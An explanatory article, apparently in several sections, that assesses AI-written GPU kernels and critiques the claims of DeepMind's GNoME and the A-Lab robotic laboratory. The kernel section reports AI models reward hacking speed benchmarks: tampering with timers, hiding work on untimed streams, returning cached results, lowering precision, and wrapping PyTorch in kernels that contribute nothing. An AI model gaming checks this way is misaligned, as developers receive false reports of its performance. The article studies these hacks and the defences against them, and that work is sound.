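After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch and correct on all four versions of the input. Zhang and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to read the code of each one, although both models had written some of the kernels. The researchers then read the six that both models flagged, cleared two and classed four as hacks.

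The fastest of the four, by Kimi K2.6, had a speedup of 8.3x. It was supposed to compare a table of about a billion predictions with 32,768 target values, one for each column, and report the average error, but it assigned the targets to the rows instead. The test data was random, so the average over a billion entries came out nearly the same either way and the result stayed within the tolerance. This looks more like a bug than a trick, but the kernel would give the wrong answer on real data.

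Another task is to compute the running product of the numbers in each row. When all of them are below 1, the product shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which happens after about 150 of the 32,768 numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops at that point, for a speedup of 4.3x. Its answers are correct unless an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row, because otherwise the product stays at zero. The speedup depends on the product reaching zero early. The harness times every kernel only on the original numbers, so its timings would not show if the speedup disappeared on other inputs.

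The other two hacks produced very small speedups. One replaced a final rescaling step with a constant that is nearly always right (1.1x), and the other started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random values (1.02x).

The two kernels that the researchers cleared had fixed dimensions written into the code. One always processes 64 channels, as its task specifies. Fixing such a number in advance can allow a compiler to produce faster code, and human specialists use the same technique. This causes no problems for someone who runs one model with fixed dimensions, but nobody can rely on a ReLU that works only for positive numbers.

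Zhang and colleagues count four hacks among 453 kernels, which is less than 1%, but more of the kernels are wrong. The count excludes another eight that Claude flagged and GPT-5.5 had passed, which they describe as incorrect simplifications whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. When they removed the test inputs from the prompts for the four tasks with confirmed hacks and asked for new kernels, the shortcuts disappeared. They did not try this on the whole benchmark because someone would have to write a new description of the inputs for every task by hand.

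### Faster than the hardware allows

Simple arithmetic shows, without hidden tests, that something was wrong with a 374x speedup for ReLU. The input has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, which is 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A real ReLU kernel must read all of it from memory and write an output of the same size, for a total of 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that does this work could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

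PyTorch took 6.97 milliseconds on the enlarged ReLU task when the Stanford lab measured it on an H100, which has slower memory than the H200. Even if PyTorch were no faster on the H200, a genuine kernel could achieve a speedup of at most about 2.6x.

For other operations, arithmetic sets the limit. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices on an H100. This takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations, which need 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of 990 trillion per second. Reading the two matrices and writing the result needs only 0.03 milliseconds, so the limit is 0.138 milliseconds. The lab advises suspicion even of kernels that only come close to this limit, because the estimate assumes perfect use of the chip.

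Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built an entire benchmark around such limits. The researchers, at Nvidia, took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest possible time for each on the company's B200 GPU. Instead of a speedup, a kernel receives the score

*S* = (*T*_b − *T*_min) / ((*T*_k − *T*_min) + (*T*_b − *T*_min)),

where *T*_k is the kernel's time, *T*_b the baseline's and *T*_min the hardware limit. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

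A slow baseline can no longer produce an impossible score, since a kernel within the limit never scores above 1. If a kernel runs faster than the limit, the researchers look for an exploit or a mistake in their own calculation. The calculation uses only the sizes of the inputs, so a kernel may also run faster than the limit legitimately by using a pattern in the data. Many faulty kernels are too slow to exceed the limit, as Hari and colleagues found with their own. Kimi K2.6's kernel with the misplaced targets, for example, still read its whole table.

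### What Nvidia's agents tried

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on all their tasks to obtain strong baselines. The agents submitted roughly 4,000 kernels over several rounds, and the harness rejected 589 of them, or 14.5%, for reward hacking.

| Type of exploit | Rejected kernels | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | computes with fewer digits than the task calls for and converts the result back |
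| Tampering with the timer | 134 | replaces the functions that measure the running time |
| Hidden streams | 100 | does its work on a stream that the timer does not cover |
| Stored results | 67 | keeps the answer from the correctness check and returns it during timing |

The remaining rejections involved rarer methods, such as moving the work to a background process or skipping the computation after the first successful check.

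Lowering precision, the most common type, is an exploit under some rules but not others. Lin and colleagues accept it if the result stays within strict tolerances, and Zhang and colleagues consider TF32, which also reduces precision, part of a fair baseline. Replacing the timer is an exploit under any rules because the resulting time is meaningless.

Lin and colleagues now change the memory addresses between runs, clear the GPU's cache, check that nobody has altered the timing functions, and ban additional streams. Before a submission runs, a language model reads it, and a person reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline. The researchers accept that the ban on streams also excludes some legitimate programs.

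Tehrani, Emara and colleagues at the company Makora met milder problems when they trained GPT-5 with rewards for correct and fast kernels. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), lists six types of hack. In all of them, PyTorch does the computation and the custom kernel is either missing or contributes nothing. One program runs PyTorch's operation and passes the result through a kernel that copies it. Another contains a proper kernel behind a condition that is never true. Such programs cannot be much faster than PyTorch, but they give the right answer and so earn an undeserved reward. Makora checks for these hacks with a program that traces whether the code ever reaches a custom kernel, and with a language model that reads the code. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a related problem, "lazy optimization", in which a model writes trivially correct kernels that bring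 no meaningful speedup.

### How good the models are

An average of 0.88x makes GPT-5.5 look worse than it is. Its kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and on 65% of those in Level 2, where the average is even lower. The averages are low because the slower kernels trail PyTorch by more than the faster ones beat it. A developer can time each kernel before using it and keep PyTorch wherever PyTorch is faster. For GELU, which PyTorch ran as seven separate steps in this task, GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that was 8.5 times as fast and correct on all four versions of the input. TF32 doesn't affect that result, because GELU involves no matrix multiplication.

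The average also depends on the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues accept errors of up to 0.001. With a limit of 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average on Level 1 rises from 0.90x to 1.25x, because many slow kernels then count as incorrect and drop out of the average. They have a good reason for the looser limit, since a correct kernel may add numbers in a different order. But their finding that no model averages above 1x at any level holds only at that limit. Their baseline, ordinary PyTorch, favors the models, because compiled PyTorch would have been harder to beat on many Level 2 and Level 3 tasks.

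The models also wrote each kernel in a single attempt, without seeing compiler errors or running times, whereas agents test and revise their kernels many times. On Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the agents' final kernels had a median score of 0.732 relative to the PyTorch reference, so the median kernel closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the hardware limit.

Tehrani and colleagues report a similar difference between a single attempt and a search. In one attempt, their version of GPT-5 averaged 0.81x the speed of PyTorch's compiler and beat it on 22% of the tasks. Makora's agent, which generates and refines many kernels, averaged 2.12x and beat the compiler on 73%. These results suggest that search makes a large difference, but in both cases the developers of the agents also built the harness. Makora used different tasks and a different baseline from Zhang and colleagues, so its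 2.12x is not directly comparable with their 0.88x. To confirm the gain from search, an independent group would have to run the agent's kernels on inputs the agent had never seen, against a baseline with TF32 on.

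## GNoME: 2.2 million predicted crystals and how many were new materials

Checking a predicted crystal means making it, which can take a chemist months, so claims about new materials depend heavily on calculation. The largest such claim came on 29 November 2023, when Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), the accompanying paper in *Nature*, called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

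The chemists who examined the list most closely accept that the underlying method is sound, but they doubt that many of the crystals would form as predicted. They found few that a chemist would consider new or useful.

### Three totals

Before GNoME, researchers knew of about 48,000 crystals on the convex hull, meaning that no combination of other known phases had a lower calculated energy. About 20,000 came from experiments and 28,000 from calculations. GNoME found 2.2 million structures below this hull, but only 381,000 of them lie on the updated hull, which is calculated with the new structures included. Counting the older crystals still on it, the updated hull has 421,000 crystals.

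A crystal can count towards the first total but not the second if the search also finds another crystal that makes it unstable. In the earlier example of elements A and X, the known compound AX is at −1.0 electronvolts per atom. A candidate A₂X at −0.70 is below the old hull, which is at −0.67 for that composition. But if the search also finds A₃X at −0.60, a mixture of A₃X and AX averages −0.73 at the same composition, so A₂X should decompose into those two. Both new compounds would then count towards the 2.2 million, but only A₃X would count towards the 381,000.

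By the paper's calculations, only 381,000 of the 2.2 million crystals are on the final hull, which leaves out more than 80%. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), explains the difference, but its headline uses the larger number. It also equates the 2.2 million crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. It doesn't show the calculation, which probably starts from the 28,000 crystals that earlier computational projects found in about a decade. At 2,800 a year, 2.2 million would take 786 years. But those 28,000 crystals were all on the hull, so the fair comparison is with GNoME's 381,000, which would take 136 years.

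### How the search works

GNoME's main search repeats four steps:

1. It takes known crystals and replaces some of their elements with others. The choice of replacements follows statistics on which elements stand in for each other in known crystals, loosened to allow rarer swaps.
2. A graph neural network predicts the energy of each candidate. The network represents every atom as a node, links atoms that are less than 4 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and passes information along the links. GNoME discards candidates whose predicted energy is too far above the hull.
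3. For the remaining candidates, density functional theory moves the atoms to positions of lower energy and calculates the energy of the result.
4. The new energies become training data for the next network, and the new stable crystals join the starting material for further substitutions.

The first search started from crystals in the 2021 versions of two databases, Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, and generated more than a billion candidates over six rounds. The share of calculated candidates that were stable rose from under 6% to over 80%, while the network's average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. A second search started from chemical formulas alone, tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising formula, and reached a success rate of 33%.

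These success rates measure how well the network predicts the results of density functional theory, not how often a chemist could make the crystal. To check the theory, Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of the energies with a more accurate approximation. Among the crystals with two or three elements, 84% remained stable, compared with 90% of the Materials Project's own, so one faulty approximation is unlikely to have produced most of the list. But both calculations put a definite element at every position and ignore temperature, so both would be wrong in the same way about a crystal that is disordered in reality.

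GNoME's developers introduced partial substitution, the step most relevant to the later criticism. Earlier searches usually replaced every atom of an element. GNoME can also replace only some of them, so that two elements occupy positions that one element filled before. This can lead to real compounds, such as the double perovskites, in which two different metals alternate in a regular pattern. Of the 381,000 stable crystals, 232,477 (61%) came from a partial substitution.

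In its main search, GNoME allowed a substitution only if the resulting formula was missing from both databases. Merchant and colleagues point out that comparing formulas avoids the errors of software that compares structures. But if two elements are nearly interchangeable, every new ratio between them passes this novelty test as a new compound.

### Credible, novel and useful

In April 2024, two experimental chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a detailed critique, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024). They propose that a predicted material should meet three conditions. It should be credible, meaning that someone could make it, and novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of a known compound. There should also be some evidence that it is useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that meet all three.

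They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer, a selection within Materials Project, looking for obvious problems. From the larger Stable Structure database, they drew ten entries at random and tallied the symmetries of all 384,870. The 250 entries show what kinds of errors occur but not how often, and a sample of ten gives only a rough idea of frequency.

Some of the 250 break basic rules of chemistry. TbSmF₃₀ has 30 fluorine atoms for one terbium and one samarium atom. As 3+ ions, these two metals should bind only six. Many of the other fluorine atoms form F₂ molecules inside the crystal, and no known fluoride contains such molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that the calculations mishandle elements that are normally gases. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, found a similar case, H₂O₁₁. He said in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering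 'Millions of New Materials?'* that most high school students could see it does not look right.

Other entries are believable but hardly new. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ replaces the phosphorus in K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, which researchers described in 1976, with arsenic and has almost the same structure. Arsenates and phosphates often share a structure, so few chemists would be surprised by this prediction.

Many entries contain elements that nobody could use. In the large database, 18,138 entries include promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of natural actinium, yet about 6,754 entries contain it. Another 23,529 entries include technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up nearly 11% of the database, and a simple filter would have removed them.

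Cheetham and Seshadri found a related compound with a known structure for each of the ten random entries. One entry was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, a compound of hafnium, iridium, nitrogen, niobium and zirconium. Hafnium and zirconium are so similar that they would almost certainly mix at random in a crystal, and niobium would probably mix with them too. If M stands for any of the three, the formula becomes M₁₆Ir₈N₄, or M₄Ir₂N. Zr₄Ir₂N has been in the literature since 1967.

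All ten sampled entries resembled known crystals, which suggests that most entries do, but tens of thousands might not. If a quarter of all entries had no known relative, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they have found none.

Merchant and colleagues, by contrast, count 45,500 new prototypes, or patterns of atomic arrangement, compared with 8,000 in Materials Project. The two findings can both be true, because a predicted crystal with two elements where a known crystal has one counts as a new pattern. If those two elements mix at random when the material is made in the laboratory, it has the known crystal structure.

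The symmetry count suggests that this happens often. A crystal's space group is the set of movements, such as rotations and reflections, that leave it unchanged. Most known inorganic crystals are centrosymmetric, meaning they have a point through which every atom can be reflected onto an identical one. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimental structures, only one of the 24 most common space groups lacks such a point, and it accounts for 1% of the structures. In GNoME's database, the four most common space groups all lack one, and by the counts in Cheetham and Seshadri's table they cover 35% of the entries. Pnma, one of the two most common groups in the ICSD, accounts for about 8% of the structures there but 1.56% in GNoME's database, where it ranks 16th.

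The count is stronger evidence than the hand-picked examples because it covers every entry. It does not show which individual crystals are wrong, and some known compounds do lose symmetry when they cool. But Cheetham and Seshadri saw no sign of symmetry loss from cooling in the entries they read, and ordering similar elements lowers the symmetry in the same way.

### Two metals in one place: TbSmSeO₂

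Cheetham and Seshadri show the effect with TbSmSeO₂, a predicted compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen. Its closest known relative is La₂SeO₂, whose structure was published in 1960. The unit cell of La₂SeO₂ contains two lanthanum atoms, which swap places when the crystal is reflected through its centre. Replacing one with terbium and the other with samarium removes this symmetry, because the reflection would put a terbium atom where a samarium atom belongs. A database will therefore record TbSmSeO₂ under a different space group.

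The calculation has to assign the two metals to separate positions, but in a real crystal they could easily mix. Both form ions with a charge of 3+, and their radii, 0.92 and 0.96 Å, differ by only 4%. Chemists make most inorganic compounds at high temperatures. At 1,000 °C, the entropy of random mixing would favour the disordered crystal by about 30 meV per atom, since two of every five atoms are these metals and could swap positions. Separating two such similar ions is unlikely to lower the energy by that much.

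Cheetham and Seshadri call it a "virtual certainty" that the metals would mix. A chemist who combined the ingredients would get the La₂SeO₂ structure with terbium and samarium scattered over the lanthanum positions, and could vary their proportions freely. Perhaps nobody has made this exact mixture, so it could count as new to the literature, but an expert would consider it a routine variant.

This kind of variation can produce a very large number of entries. One example in the critique, Dy₆Y₂Ho₁₁Lu(Cd₃Ru)₂, has 20 positions for rare-earth metals and yttrium, filled with four elements. Yttrium and the 14 rare earths that Cheetham and Seshadri count are chemically very similar. These 15 elements can fill 20 positions in about 1.4 billion proportions, and a test that compares only formulas would treat each one as a new compound.

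Nobody seems to have counted how many of GNoME's crystals would be disordered. The 61% that descend from partial substitutions is a poor estimate, because some pairs of elements differ enough to stay ordered. The experiments by Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that the problem is common, but they covered a different and much smaller set of compounds.

Merchant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation near the end of their paper, where they list the entropy of different atomic arrangements among the open problems, along with whether anyone can synthesise the crystals. Given that caveat, "stable materials known to humanity" is an overstatement.

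### Duplicates

A different criticism came from Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues, who look for crystals that appear in a database more than once. Duplicates are hard to spot because a crystal repeats endlessly and can be described with many different unit cells, so two files that look unrelated may contain the same crystal. Kurlin's group lists the distances from each atom to its nearest neighbours, which don't depend on the choice of cell, and compares these lists. According to *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026), if two crystals differ by 0.02 Å on one such measure, some atom has to move by at least 0.01 Å before they match exactly.

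Chawla (2025), in *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, an article for *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported in December 2025 that the group had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database, as well as 43 triplets and one quadruplet. More than 10% of the stable crystals, the article said, might be near-duplicates of existing ones. Slides for a talk in July 2026 by Kurlin's colleague Olga Anosova give a breakdown. From these tables in Anosova (2026), in *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, one can calculate the shares of the 384,870 entries:

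| What the GNoME entry matches | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another GNoME entry, with an identical file | 2,311 | 0.6% |
| Another GNoME entry, after rounding to 0.01 Å | 6,088 | 1.6% |
| Another GNoME entry, after rounding to 0.1 Å | 43,624 | 11.3% |
| An ICSD structure, within 0.01 Å | 2,454 | 0.6% |
| An ICSD structure, within 0.03 Å | 13,165 | 3.4% |
| A Materials Project structure, within 0.01 Å | 3,457 | 0.9% |
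| A Materials Project structure, within 0.03 Å | 24,416 | 6.3% |

The 1,224 duplicate pairs apparently include those within larger groups. The 1,089 ordinary pairs, plus three pairs for each triplet and six for each quadruplet, add up to 1,224. Deleting the surplus copies would remove 1,178 entries, or 0.3% of the database. This would barely change the total, but the duplicates suggest poor quality control, especially since one duplicated file places two pairs of sodium atoms on top of each other.

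The figure of more than 10% probably comes from the third row, the only one above 10%. If so, most of these entries resemble other GNoME crystals, and the article was wrong to describe them as near-duplicates of existing ones. The figure also depends heavily on the rounding, falling to 1.6% at 0.01 Å.

A geometric match also does not mean that two crystals are the same compound. Anosova shows three crystals that share no elements but whose atoms occupy the same positions to within 0.0001 Å: LiScPdPt from GNoME, HfInCu₂ from the ICSD and MnZnAu₂ from Materials Project. Many compounds with this type of formula have a simple cubic structure in which symmetry fixes every position and only the size of the cell can vary, so a few close matches are expected. A chemist would call LiScPdPt a new composition in a known structure, which makes it modestly novel rather than a duplicate.

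Kurlin's group has stronger evidence where crystals with different elements have exactly the same coordinates. The largest set of these contains nine entries, all with six cadmium atoms, two ruthenium atoms and 20 atoms of rare earths or yttrium, like the compound in Cheetham and Seshadri's critique. They differ only in the proportions of terbium, dysprosium, holmium and yttrium. Kurlin's coauthor Daniel Widdowson told *Chemical & Engineering News* that the simulation should have shifted the atoms after each substitution, so one would expect near-duplicates but not exact ones. The nine entries also illustrate the problem of interchangeable elements, since their formulas all describe the same arrangement of atoms.

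The article also criticised databases of experimental structures, and curators at the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre replied in February 2026. In *Duplicate Dilemma*, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues argue that near-duplicates are normal in an experimental record, because different groups measure the same compound, or one group measures it at several temperatures. They explicitly contrast this with a computed database of new structures. Their defence is reasonable for their own collection, where the group had found near-duplicates in 0.92% of the structures it analysed. It does not apply to GNoME, because a second copy of a prediction lacks the new information that a second measurement of a crystal provides.

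In April 2026, Kurlin answered in *Duplicate dilemma* that if crystals that differ by less than some threshold count as the same, a long chain of tiny changes can make any crystal count as the same as any other. He therefore defines two crystals as the same only if they match exactly after a rotation and a shift. That definition is consistent, but it can't settle how different a crystal must be before a chemist would call it new. It would count every slightly altered copy as a separate structure, so his group also measures distances between crystals.

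By the time Chawla's article appeared, there were calls to retract the GNoME paper. *Nature* has since corrected the related paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose results DeepMind had promoted alongside GNoME. Kurlin reports that correction but none for GNoME, and Anosova mentions none in slides from July 2026, so the GNoME paper appears to stand as published. Retraction would be a severe response to duplicates that make up less than 1% of the entries. The overstatement about stable materials is more serious, and a correction that called them predicted crystals would fix most of it.

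### DeepMind's reply

DeepMind told 404 Media in April 2024, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It said that GNoME represented "orders of magnitude more candidate materials" than were previously known, and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of them independently. It also said that many of the crystals shared a known structure with different elements, and that this was by design. The word "candidate" makes the claim more modest than the one in *Nature*, but "orders of magnitude" goes further, since an increase from 48,000 to 421,000 is about ninefold.

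DeepMind's best evidence that the predicted crystals are stable is that other researchers independently made hundreds of them. In January 2023, Merchant and colleagues searched the ICSD for crystals that matched GNoME's predictions and found 736. The announcement says that external researchers created these "new structures" in concurrent work. But according to the paper's methods section, only 184 of them had been discovered since the project began. Chemists had apparently reported the other 552 earlier.

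The older crystals can still be evidence that GNoME predicts real structures, if it did not start from them, but they cannot support a claim of novelty. The 184 are more impressive, because a prediction that matches an experiment DeepMind hadn't seen is good evidence that the method can find compounds worth making. One of DeepMind's examples is Li₄MgGe₂S₇, an optical material that another group published in 2021. But the 184 are a small part of the 381,000 on the list, and chemists don't choose what to make at random, so these matches are weak evidence about the rest.

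In the same search, Merchant and colleagues could compare structures for 4,180 experimental entries whose formulas matched GNoME's, and only 736 (18%) of the structures matched. For formulas added to Materials Project after the 2021 snapshot, the structures agreed in 91% of cases. Materials Project consists largely of calculations, so GNoME may agree much better with other calculations than with experiments. Merchant and colleagues consider their matching conservative and the 736 a lower limit. Disorder could also explain some of the mismatches, since a strict comparison may fail when the real crystal mixes two elements that GNoME kept apart.

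The reply that known structures were intended is partly fair. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves regard finding new compositions within known structure types as an important goal, and they were impressed that GNoME had found a plausible one, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, in a well-known family of alloys. But their objection that many of the substituted elements would mix at random still applies, even if the substitutions were deliberate.

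DeepMind's reply hardly addresses usefulness. The *Nature* paper lists about 52,000 layered materials and 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which could serve as solid electrolytes in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the proposed conductors contain soft anions, such as iodide or telluride. Lithium moves easily past such ions, but the compounds tend to break down at battery voltages. Oxides and fluorides are more durable but bind lithium too tightly, and a low calculated energy doesn't help with this trade-off.

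Cheetham and Seshadri also say that nobody has demonstrated a function for any of the listed compositions. That is too sweeping if the list includes the independently made crystals, some of which have known optical or superconducting properties. But the chemists who measured those properties deserve the credit for them. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that about 50,000 inorganic crystals were already known and that scientists had studied the properties of only a fraction of them. A longer list of untested compounds may not save much work for someone looking for a better battery.

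The number of new materials in GNoME's list therefore remains unknown. Chemists have confirmed 184 of the predictions as compounds first made during the project. The number of new compounds that could be made is probably far higher, but it is likely far below 381,000 once one removes the radioactive compounds and counts each family of interchangeable elements once. In August 2024, Google DeepMind expanded the release to more than 520,000 materials by including those up to 1 meV per atom above the hull. Slides from October 2024 by Aykol (2024), one of the paper's authors, still describe 2.2 million crystals as stable with respect to Materials Project.

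The calculations have another use even if the crystals do not exist. Merchant and colleagues used them to train a model that predicts the forces between atoms, so that researchers can simulate how a material behaves when heated. They tested how well it identified good ion conductors at about 730 °C among 623 compositions absent from its training data, and its errors fell steadily as the training set grew. Even an entry such as TbSmSeO₂ can help train such a model, because the same physical laws determine the forces between atoms whether or not the arrangement ever forms.

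## A-Lab: a robotic laboratory's 41 new compounds and the correction in Nature

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, *Nature* also published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The paper described A-Lab, a facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes predicted compounds with little human help. Robots mix and heat powders, while software chooses the recipes and identifies the products. The paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Other chemists soon objected that the software had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known. A correction published in *Nature* in January 2026 changed the count to 36 of 57 and withdrew the claim that the compounds were new to science.

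### Seventeen days of experiments

The 58 targets came from Materials Project, and the team also checked their stability against DeepMind's data. Szymanski and colleagues started with compounds that Materials Project labelled "theoretical" and placed on the convex hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. They left out compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. They also removed every composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. After further filters, 432 candidates remained. The team calculated that 146 of these would be stable in air and chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

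For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes by looking for similar compounds in the literature, and another model chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target. If the share was above 50%, A-Lab stopped working on that target. Otherwise it chose a new recipe based on the reactions it had observed.

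This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they produced two simpler phosphates, which would release only 8 meV per atom in forming the target, so the reaction stalled. A-Lab tried other combinations of ingredients and found one that produced a different intermediate compound, which would release 77 meV per atom in forming the target. At 1,000 °C, this mixture gave a product that was 75% target.

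A-Lab tested 355 recipes, and by its own analysis 37% produced their target compound. People later made two more of the targets by regrinding the samples or heating them to higher temperatures, which brought the total to 43.

### How a powder pattern identifies a crystal

The claim rests on X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers, and each layer reflects a small part of an X-ray beam. At most angles the reflections cancel out, but they reinforce each other when 2*d* sin *θ* = *λ*, where *d* is the distance between layers, *λ* the wavelength and *θ* the angle between the beam and the layers. For layers 4.20 Å apart and a wavelength of 1.54 Å, the beam turns by 2*θ* = 21.1°. A detector records the intensity at each angle, and the series of peaks is the diffraction pattern. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights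 depend on which atoms are where in it, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

A powder contains a huge number of tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so reflections that a single crystal would send to different places overlap in one graph. The overlap removes some information, and two different structures can give the same pattern.

Chemists usually interpret a powder pattern by Rietveld refinement. The chemist enters the structures that the sample might contain, and a computer calculates their combined pattern. It then adjusts the unit cells, the amounts and other details until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The refinement doesn't consider structures the chemist didn't enter, so a good fit to the target shows only that the target could explain the pattern. To show that the sample contains the target, the chemist also has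 to show that known compounds explain the pattern less well.

A-Lab automated both steps. A neural network, trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals with the same elements, picked the likely ingredients of the sample. A second model then did the refinement. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, it was trained on eight patterns, all of the same lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. The team tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds. That seems a narrow basis for judging products that contain up to 33 elements between them.

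### An ordered target and its disordered twin

Robert Palgrave, the London chemist who had criticised GNoME's H₂O₁₁, posted his doubts about A-Lab on X soon after the paper appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then proposed a fuller analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), their group examined all 43 compounds and found that most of the problems came from site disorder, which Materials Project's calculations leave out.

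One of the 43 is Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. In the predicted structure, tin and antimony occupy separate positions. Chemists had described a compound with the same proportions of these elements in the 1980s, but its tin and antimony share positions at random. To claim a new compound, A-Lab would have had to show that the tin and antimony in its sample were ordered.

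The diffraction pattern can hardly show whether the tin and antimony ions in this compound are ordered, because they have 46 electrons each and scatter X-rays almost equally. Ordering adds some peaks, but they are so weak that the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered versions look nearly identical. A-Lab's software fitted the ordered structure to the measured pattern. Leeman and colleagues fitted the same pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. They concluded that A-Lab had most likely made the known compound, since the data could be explained without a new one. The known compound is related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used in a form containing tin.

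For Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, the X-ray pattern does distinguish the predicted structure from one in which magnesium and nickel mix at random. In the predicted structure, all the nickel is in alternate layers of atoms, and the layers between contain only magnesium. The two kinds of layer reflect X-rays differently, which produces a peak at about 21.1°. In the random structure, all the layers are alike on average, so their reflections cancel exactly and the peak disappears. The measured pattern has no peak there.

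The structure file that Szymanski and colleagues supplied for this compound also had the metals mixed at random, unlike the prediction. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the unit cell shortens steadily from 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The cell in A-Lab's file measures 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way between the two, which fits a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. The corrected supplement cites a 1992 paper that reported this exact mixture.

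### Counting the errors

Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems into four types and counted them among the 36 compounds that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, including the two made with human help. For the other seven compounds, the target made up less than half of the product by A-Lab's estimate.

| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
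| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the elements are ordered, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature as predicted | 3 |

Many compounds have more than one of these problems, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ has none.

In one poor fit, for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ (a compound of barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen), A-Lab's calculated pattern left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of them leftover starting materials. They estimated that 44% of the sample was a barium tin oxide without zirconium and 21% was the known disordered version of the target. Even if that version counts as the target, the sample falls well short of A-Lab's 50% threshold.

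Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab made three of its 58 targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%. Other researchers had published all three between 2021 and 2023, so Leeman's group concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for some compounds than for others. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they say their own fits could be improved. For most of the 18 phosphates, they offer only preliminary matches with known compounds. For some targets, such as KBaPrWO₆, they argue mainly that A-Lab's fit is meaningless, which leaves open what the sample contained. They showed convincingly that the paper had not established any new compound, but they did not rule out that some samples contained one. They put the burden of proof on whoever claims a discovery, as chemists normally do.

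Their verdict seems harsh for CaFe₂P₂O₉. In 2023, mineralogists described crocobelonite, a mineral with this composition. According to A-Lab's supplement, the mineralogists' paper came out after Szymanski and colleagues submitted theirs in May of that year. A-Lab had apparently made the compound before anyone published a report of it, so it deserves some credit for an independent discovery.

### Ceder's reply

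Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, answered Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented additional data that he argued confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. He said he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He added that the team had never meant to hand the whole discovery process over to AI.

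A laboratory can reasonably work with rough fits if people check the results afterwards, but A-Lab also uses its fits to decide when to stop. If the software mistakes a known compound for the target, A-Lab records a success and ends the search. The 41 successes in the abstract also depended on these identifications.

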